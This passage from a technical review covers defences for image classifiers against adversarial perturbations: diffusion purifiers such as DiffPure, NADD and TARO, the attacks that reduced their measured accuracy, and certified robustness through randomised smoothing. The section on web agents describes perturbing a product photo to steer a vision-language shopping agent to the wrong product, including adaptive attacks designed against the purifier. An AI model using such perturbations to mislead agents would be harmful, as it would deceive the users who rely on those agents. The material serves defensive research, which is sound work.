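The purifier provided nearly all the protection against the unaware attacker, since the detector rejected almost as many normal images as adversarial ones. The purifier was useless against the adaptive attacker who ignored the detector, but the detector stopped 30.1% of those attacks.

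Trying to evade the detector made the attack less successful. Matsumura and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, since keeping the code near a normal centre limits how much a perturbation can mislead the classifier. But an attacker who knows the whole system can ignore the detector, so the results support a claim of stopping at most 30.3% of adaptive attacks. Reaching 30.3% also required rejecting 9.2% of normal images. With a threshold that rejected only 1.0% of them, the system stopped 20.1% of the same attacks.

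## Do diffusion models remove adversarial perturbations more reliably?

An ordinary denoising autoencoder corrects its input in a single step. A diffusion purifier first adds random noise to the input, then removes the noise in many small steps, ideally removing the perturbation with it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method as DiffPure. In the paper's tests, DiffPure kept more accuracy under attack than earlier purifiers and most adversarially trained classifiers. Better attacks have since greatly reduced that accuracy.

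### How DiffPure works

DiffPure needs a diffusion model trained on clean images, and it works with any existing classifier. It has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise). Nie and colleagues mostly used 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.15 for ImageNet.
2. Add noise to the input x all at once: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* increases.
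3. Denoise from t* back to 0 in small steps. Each step follows the density gradient at the current noise level and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Give the result to the classifier.

With the usual noise schedule, t* = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32 to pixel values that run from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 changes each value by about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise hides it at any single pixel. Nie and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and perturbed images falls steadily as the noise increases.

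The proof doesn't establish how close they are at a particular noise level. The perturbation has a length of about 3.3 over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, while the noise along the perturbation's direction is typically only 0.32. The divergence between noisy versions of an image and noisy versions of its perturbed copy is still about 52 nats. Someone who knew what the perturbation looked like could therefore easily find it, and it disappears only if the denoiser treats it as noise.

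For the thermometer data, a perfect diffusion purifier keeps a share of each deviation that depends on the noise level. On average, this is the same share that the best single-step denoiser keeps at that noise level.

| Variance of the added noise | Share kept across the diagonal | Share kept along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 16 | 0.06% | 20% |

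Too little noise leaves half of a change that makes the thermometers disagree, while too much removes most of the information about the room's temperature. In images, heavy noise can erase the class, so the purifier can turn a photograph of a dog into a convincing image of a cat. When Nie and colleagues raised t*, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The best t* for perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 was about 0.075.

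### How the measured robustness fell

The table shows several results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. All of them used the same design of classifier.

| Test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2022, gradient that ignores the purifier's effect, 8/255 | 81.4% |
| 2022, approximate gradient through the purifier, 8/255 | 70.6% |
| 2023, stronger test, 8/255 | 46.9% |
| 2026, low-frequency changes, limited by how different the image looks | 0.0% |

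Nie and colleagues reported both 2022 figures for the same purifier at the same noise level. The 70.6% comes from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and is the fairer figure because those attacks took the purifier into account.

*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers to randomness, unstable gradients and the large amount of memory needed to store the results of every step. Athalye and colleagues had already found randomness and unstable gradients in other defences. A gradient that shrinks by 10% at each of 100 steps ends up at less than 0.003% of its original size.

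Nie and colleagues saved memory by reconstructing the intermediate images instead of storing them. But Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that this gives inexact gradients and can overstate accuracy, as Lee and Kim showed in 2023.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) uses low-frequency perturbations. These vary slowly across the image, as natural lighting and colour do, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them. They resemble changes along the diagonal in the thermometer example. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) tested this attack on a version of DiffPure and on a purifier that denoises in one step. Accuracy was 0.0% with both, in three runs of 64 images each.

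That result isn't directly comparable with the others, because DiffBreak limits how different the altered image looks, according to a measure of perceptual similarity, rather than how much each pixel changes. It still shows that attackers can defeat standard diffusion purifiers completely if they are allowed to make changes that fit the purifier's model of natural images.

Wesego and Rooshenas also re-examined CLIPure, a purifier that adjusts an image's representation in small steps. Its designers had reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% for two versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the original test, the attack treated each adjustment as a constant, so it couldn't account for how the adjustments depended on the input. When Wesego and Rooshenas corrected this, the accuracy of both versions fell to 0.0%.

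### Why does any robustness remain?

Nie and colleagues argue that DiffPure is robust because it returns images to the distribution of clean data. This is the manifold argument again, and it has the same weakness. Low-frequency perturbations succeed because the altered image is still likely under the diffusion model.

A purifier can also return an input to the manifold without recovering the original image. Suppose a perfect diffusion purifier adds noise of variance 0.25 to an unperturbed thermometer pair at the average temperature. Its output is a plausible pair of readings, but it typically lies about 0.68 away from the original along the diagonal, more than twice the length of the 0.3 perturbation considered earlier.

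Nie and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one, but it doesn't show that purification brings the image any closer to the original. The limit equals the length of the perturbation when there is no purification, and it grows as more noise is added. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 and t* = 0.1, it is more than eight times that length.

Making the purified image closer to the input can even be harmful. Nguyen and colleagues observe that GDMP, a purifier that steers its output towards its input, tends to reconstruct the adversarial perturbation too.

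Nie and colleagues' tests on photographs of faces suggest that a realistic output isn't enough if the model doesn't recover the original image. The classifier had to decide whether a person was wearing glasses, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/255.

| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Image generator, searching for the closest face | 97.8% | 10.8% |
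| Image generator, with an encoder choosing the face | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| DiffPure (t* = 0.5) | 93.8% | 90.6% |

The two middle rows both use StyleGAN2, which is known for realistic faces, but their results differ greatly, presumably because the search fits the input more closely and so reproduces more of the perturbation. The two purifiers that did best under attack also lost the most accuracy on clean photographs. All of these figures come from an attack that used approximate gradients, so the true accuracies may be lower.

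A third explanation is randomness. Yiming Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that it is the main source of diffusion purifiers' robustness, according to *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026). An experiment by Nie and colleagues supports this. When they kept the noise added at the start but made the denoising steps deterministic, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They suggest the deterministic version is easier to attack because its output is more predictable.

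Random denoising makes the output harder to predict, and it also removes more of the perturbation. In the thermometer example, with noise of variance 0.25, the random version keeps 4% of a change across the diagonal, while the deterministic version keeps the square root of that share, about 20%, because it has to preserve the spread of the data without adding new variation.

But randomness alone isn't enough. Nie and colleagues also tested a random sampler that used only the density gradient at zero noise, and it reached 38.5%, no better than the deterministic version. They think it did poorly because that gradient is unreliable for noisy or perturbed inputs.

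Fixing the random numbers is one way to separate these effects. The purifier is then a deterministic function, and we can ask how much it shrinks the differences between inputs. In the thermometer example, the purifier would still protect against changes across the diagonal even if the attacker knew every random number, but it would still offer hardly any protection against changes along it.

Protection that comes only from unpredictable outputs is weaker. If a perturbed image fools the system in 30% of attempts, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Taking a majority vote over many purified copies would make this attack less likely to succeed, but it would make the attack more likely to succeed if the image fooled the system in 60% of attempts.

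Switching between purifiers may not help much either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that perturbations of 4/255 designed against one diffusion purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against other purifiers, although the other purifiers included simple filters and image compression as well as diffusion models.

### Recent purifiers

Nguyen and colleagues' NADD, published in January 2026, uses more noise than DiffPure and tries to preserve the class differently, by pulling the image towards a target during the early denoising steps. The target is a random point within a ring around the input, close enough to show the same object but far enough away to avoid copying the perturbation. After the early steps, the pull weakens and stops, and the diffusion model finishes the image alone. NADD also adds extra noise between steps.

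NADD reached 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet against AutoAttack at 4/255, about two percentage points above the previous best result in its comparison. In 2022, DiffPure reported a slightly higher 44.39% with one classifier, but it used the older test, which can overstate accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the image can be kept within the ring's outer limit with any desired probability. For the inner limit, they prove a probability of only 1/(2√(2π)N), where N is the number of steps. That is about 0.7% for the 29 steps they used on ImageNet. They also suspect that the extra noise works partly by misleading attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. If so, a better attack could remove some of the benefit.

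TARO, which Wesego and Rooshenas published in May 2026, adjusts the input step by step instead of replacing it with a newly denoised image. At each step, it adds noise to the current image at a low level and a high level and denoises both versions. The high-noise result, u_c, has lost more of the perturbation but also more detail. The low-noise result, u_f, keeps more of both. TARO then moves the image towards

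u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

where γ is usually 1.4. If a pixel is 0.50 in the high-noise result and 0.60 in the low-noise one, the target is 0.64. A value of γ above 1 therefore exaggerates the detail that the high-noise version lacks.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, TARO was 88.3% accurate in the main test, where the attack used a simplified gradient. Accuracy fell to 71.1% when the attack used the gradient through the whole purification process, but this stricter test used only 128 images, so its margin of error is about eight points either way. Against perturbations limited by total length, accuracy in the main test was 69.2%, and an extra penalty for disagreement between the two denoised versions raised it to 89.0%.

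A combined version adds a model of what perturbations look like, trained on examples of attacks. Its accuracy was 87.5% in the stricter test and 90.1% against low-frequency changes, surprisingly close to its accuracy of about 92% on clean images. The defence may work well, but CLIPure's figures looked just as good until somebody corrected the attack. Nobody has yet confirmed TARO's results independently.

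AMRM-Pure followed in July 2026. Its 36.87% on ImageNet comes from a separate comparison, so it doesn't establish that AMRM-Pure is weaker than NADD.

### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

Most of these tests use small pictures of a single object. Lin and colleagues tested diffusion purifiers on the input to an AI agent that looks at a screen and decides what to do. The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both images and text. It was given a page from an imitation web shop with five products, each with a photo, price and rating, and had to choose the requested product.

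The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. Each pixel value could change by up to 64/255, which is easy to see, but people could still recognise the products. The perturbations also had to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply to photos. Without a defence, the full set of attacks succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

The main purifier was a faster version of an existing method called Divide-and-Conquer. With it, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of attacked pages when the attacker didn't know about the purifier. Simple filters, such as JPEG compression, fewer colours or random noise, reached at most 40.0% at settings that lowered accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did. The difference was similar on new pages and with a second model. Very strong JPEG compression reached 68.3%, but it lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 percentage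 points, compared with 3.0 for the purifier.

The noise level mattered more than the noise's location. Divide-and-Conquer normally adds more noise to the parts of an image that the model attends to, but adding the same amount everywhere made no clear difference. The next table shows the results with uniform noise.

| Noise level | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy on attacked pages |
|---|---|---|
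| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% |

SSNI, a purifier that estimates the right noise level for each image, reached only 56.7%, while a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean pages by the same amount reached 75.0%. SSNI's estimate barely changed when the photo contained a low-frequency perturbation, because such a perturbation looks like ordinary image content.

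Lin and colleagues also had the agent answer questions about text in photographs. Diffusion purifiers usually shrink their input to the size the diffusion model was trained on, here 256 × 256 pixels. A letter 12 pixels high in a photograph 1,024 pixels wide would then be only 3 pixels high. Shrinking the photographs lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points even without an attack. Cutting them into overlapping tiles and purifying each tile at full size lowered it by only 4.0 points, but this required a vote over 20 purified copies, which takes about 28 seconds per photograph on a fast graphics processor.

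The results were worse when the attacker knew the purifier and designed the perturbation against the whole system. The next table uses the full set of attacks, so the purifier's figure for attackers who didn't know about it differs slightly from the 85.0% above.

| Defence in the web shop | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Same noise everywhere, level 0.2 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
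| Divide-and-Conquer, fast version | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise outside the attended parts | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' accuracies under adaptive attack as upper limits. When they let the attack run three times as long on 20 pages and added a fresh attempt, accuracy fell by another 15 points for the fixed noise level and 2.5 points for the fast version of Divide-and-Conquer. They didn't report this check for the version that kept 80.8%. In another check, they allowed changes of up to 128/255, half of a pixel's range. Accuracy was still 30% and 35% with the two purifiers they tested, which suggests that the attack missed some perturbations that would have worked.

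### Comparison with adversarial training

Wesego and Rooshenas list results for purifiers and adversarially trained classifiers with the same large network on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2021 | 88.8% | 69.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2023 | 93.0% | 72.5% |
| DiffPure | 92.2% | 57.0% |
| TARO | 93.8% | 88.6% |

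DiffPure does clearly worse than adversarial training in this comparison, although Nie and colleagues originally reported the opposite. TARO does far better, but its figure comes from the test with the simplified gradient. In the stricter test, TARO scored 71.1% with a smaller network, compared with 66.0% for the best adversarially trained classifier in the list, a difference within the margin of error. The newest adversarially trained classifier in either comparison dates from 2023, so more recent ones may do better.

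An adversarially trained classifier is also much easier to test. It uses no noise or long series of steps, so standard attacks can calculate its gradient exactly, and its published accuracy is less likely to fall sharply in later tests.

The main advantage of purifiers is that they don't have to train on a particular kind of attack. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained against changes to individual pixel values kept 49.0% accuracy against them, but only 19.2% against perturbations limited by total length and 4.8% against an attack that slightly shifts parts of the image. DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% respectively. Better attacks would probably lower DiffPure's figures, and the results for low-frequency changes show that it doesn't protect against every kind of perturbation. Placing DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier also improved accuracy under attack.

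Purifiers make classifying an image much slower, whereas adversarial training doesn't slow it at all. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds per ImageNet picture for DiffPure and 1.08 seconds for NADD on one H100 graphics processor. Lee and Kim's purifier, which runs the diffusion model eight times, took 47 seconds.

TARO's reported speed is higher, at 1.38 seconds for 128 CIFAR-10 images, but that is with five steps and one purified copy of each image. The main accuracy tests used 20 steps and 20 copies. If the time grows in proportion, those settings would take about 0.9 seconds per 32 × 32-pixel image.

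## Can noise removal come with a proof of robustness?

The accuracies reported for purifiers are measured against particular attacks, so a better attack can lower them. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead. It adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. The share of copies that agree determines a distance within which no perturbation can change that answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest distance this method can guarantee, improving on earlier, smaller guarantees.

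### The certified radius

Let f be any classifier and ε Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that f(x + ε) produces most often. If that class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the answer stays the same for every perturbation whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is less than

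R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could change one value from black to white, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

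The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies given each label can change only a little. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. If 90% of the copies of x lie on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from x, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. Moving the cloud 0.3 towards the boundary lowers the share on the correct side to 75%. Moving it 0.64 lowers the share to 50%, which ties the vote.

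Cohen and colleagues showed that no other classifier with the same p_A can lose votes faster. With two classes, the original answer always keeps a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that the normal variable stays below z. This is more than half whenever ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A. The radius can't be any larger without further knowledge of the classifier, because the one with the flat boundary changes its answer just beyond it.

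Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent class, then 100,000 new copies to count how often that class occurred. They used this count to calculate a lower limit on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If 90% of the copies agree and σ is 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.61 with 10,000 copies and 0.4 with 100.

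They also set p_B to 1 − p_A, as if all the remaining votes went to one class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this gives no guarantee when the leading class has less than half the votes. If the top two classes have 40% and 10%, the full formula with σ = 0.5 still gives a radius of 0.26.

### Adding a denoiser

The guarantee is useful only if the classifier recognises most of the noisy copies, and ordinary classifiers don't. Noise with σ = 0.5 on a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. The noisy image looks very different from the photographs the classifier was trained on. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifier on noisy images.

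*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard classifier had a certified accuracy of 4% on its own and 33% with the denoiser. Certified accuracy was still 31% when the classifier was treated as a black box and the denoiser was trained using other classifiers. The method also raised certified accuracy for four commercial image-recognition services.

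They trained the denoiser partly to preserve the classifier's output, much as Liao and colleagues had done with their guided denoiser. This left strange artifacts in the images but gave higher certified accuracy than training on pixel error alone.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) uses an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, so it requires no new training. A diffusion model is trained on inputs of the form √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, while smoothing produces x plus noise of standard deviation σ. Multiplying the smoothed input by √α makes the two match if σ² = (1 − α)/α, which gives α = 0.8 for σ = 0.5.

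They ran the diffusion model for a single step, which gives a blurred but mostly faithful picture. The usual many-step process gives a sharper picture but adds false details, some of which belong to a different class. The fresh noise added at each step seems to be the cause, because a many-step method without that noise did better than a single step. At σ = 1, this method raised a small classifier's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%. However, it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each copy, which takes a lot of computation when certification needs thousands of copies.

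Diffusion models also make better single-step denoisers because they train on many noise levels. In another CIFAR-10 test, at σ = 0.5, accuracy was 72.3% with a model trained on the full range of noise levels, 60.1% with one trained only on σ = 0.5, and 16.2% with one trained only on σ = 0.25.

### Why the attacker's knowledge doesn't matter

The theorem holds for any function f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. Even an attacker who knows every weight of both networks can't change the vote among the noisy copies with a perturbation smaller than the certified radius. The guarantee also works from the perturbed image, which is the only one the system sees. If that image has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker moved it by less than that, the original would have received the same answer.

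Salman and colleagues' denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the system itself added, whereas ordinary purifiers have to remove an attacker's perturbation, which they may never have seen. The denoiser can fail on some noisy copies of an image, even changing a dog into a cat, as long as enough of the other copies are still classified correctly. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and therefore the certified radius, but it can't make the guarantee false.

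In the building with rooms at 18 or 22 degrees, the denoiser reduced the change needed to set off the 21-degree alarm in an 18-degree room from 3 degrees to 2.27. If we smooth the alarm with noise of standard deviation 1, it stays silent for 99.87% of the noisy copies of 18 without the denoiser, which gives a radius of 3. With the denoiser, it stays silent for 98.8% and the radius is 2.27, so the radius accounts for the denoiser's weakness.

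The guarantee covers even the low-frequency changes that defeat diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure, provided they are small enough. But the system must draw its noise after the attacker has chosen the perturbation. An attacker who could predict the noise could look for a perturbation that misleads those particular noisy copies. An attacker can also bring the vote close to a tie, which makes a system that uses few copies likely to abstain.

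### Certified accuracies

The next table shows Carlini and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Their classifier was 88.6% accurate on images without added noise.

| Noise σ | Clean images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
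| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. The zeros come from the limited number of copies. Even if all 10,000 agree, the lower limit on p_A is about 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

Part of Carlini and colleagues' improvement over Salman and colleagues comes from a better classifier. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, Salman and colleagues had reached 41%. Carlini and colleagues reached 55.7% with a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and 63.0% with one pretrained on a larger data set.

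Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to handle the denoiser's mistakes. They adjusted the added noise to make the denoised images as misleading as possible, then trained the classifier on those images. The next table compares certified accuracies on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius.

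| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, classifier trained on noise | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, no new training | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, adapted classifier | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so their figures have a margin of error of up to ten points. In their comparison, a classifier trained on ordinary denoised images scored 68%, 59%, 39% and 22%. On CIFAR-10, the best method without a denoiser still scored higher at radius 0.25, with 74.9% against 69.6%.

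The best noise level also differs from image to image, but a system can't simply choose it for each one, because a perturbation might change the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. On ImageNet, the system reached a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. It beat an earlier adaptive method at radii 0.5 and 1, but not at 2. In the paper's own tests, a fixed σ of 0.5 did better up to radius 1.5, with 64.4% at 0.5 and 52.4% at 1, but certified nothing at radius 2. The adaptive system's advantage is that it covers both small and large radii.

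Some papers summarise such results by the average certified radius, which can be misleading. If half the images have a radius of 3 and the rest have none, the average is 1.5, higher than if every image had a radius of 1. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. It also finds that training methods which raise the average make the classifier less robust on hard images.

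The main alternative to smoothing is to limit how fast a classifier's scores can change with its input. If no score can change by more than the length of the perturbation, and the top two scores differ by 1, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the answer. This method needs no noise or voting, but such networks have been hard to scale. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes a design with billions of parameters and reports higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier leading methods on four data sets, including ImageNet.

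### Cost and small radii

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 images would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Removing the noise with a diffusion model adds more time. Carlini and colleagues' system processed 825 noisy copies of small CIFAR-10 images per second, so 100,000 copies of one image took about two minutes.

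Classifying an image without calculating its radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and was 65% accurate, but it abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification almost tenfold by treating the network as linear near each image. It reports certified accuracy of at least 76% on CIFAR-10 at radii up to 3. These radii limit the sum of the absolute changes, which restricts the attacker more than the same limit on Euclidean length, so the results aren't comparable with those above. The accuracy figures also depend on how accurate the linear approximation is.

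Even with unlimited computation, the certified radii are small compared with the perturbations in most attack tests. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that smoothing still certifies only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Changing each of the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 4/255 produces a perturbation of length √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1. A radius of 0.64 guarantees safety only against changes of about 0.4/255 to every value, and a radius of 3 only against about 2/255.

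*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that converting Euclidean guarantees in this way gives state-of-the-art guarantees for per-value budgets. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, a radius of 6.1 would require a σ of about 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

Larger images don't close the gap. Cohen and colleagues point out that an image with four times the width and height in pixels can tolerate about four times as much noise, because averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter. The certified radius can then be four times as large, but a change of 4/255 to every value is also four times as long.

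On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 to every value has a length of 1.74. Sun, Mao and Vechev's adaptive system had a certified accuracy of 8.8% at radius 1.75, while the best adversarially trained classifier in Wesego and Rooshenas's comparison kept 72.5% accuracy under attack at 8/255. Better attacks could lower the 72.5%, but no attack within the radius can lower accuracy below the certified 8.8%, apart from the small chance of a sampling error.
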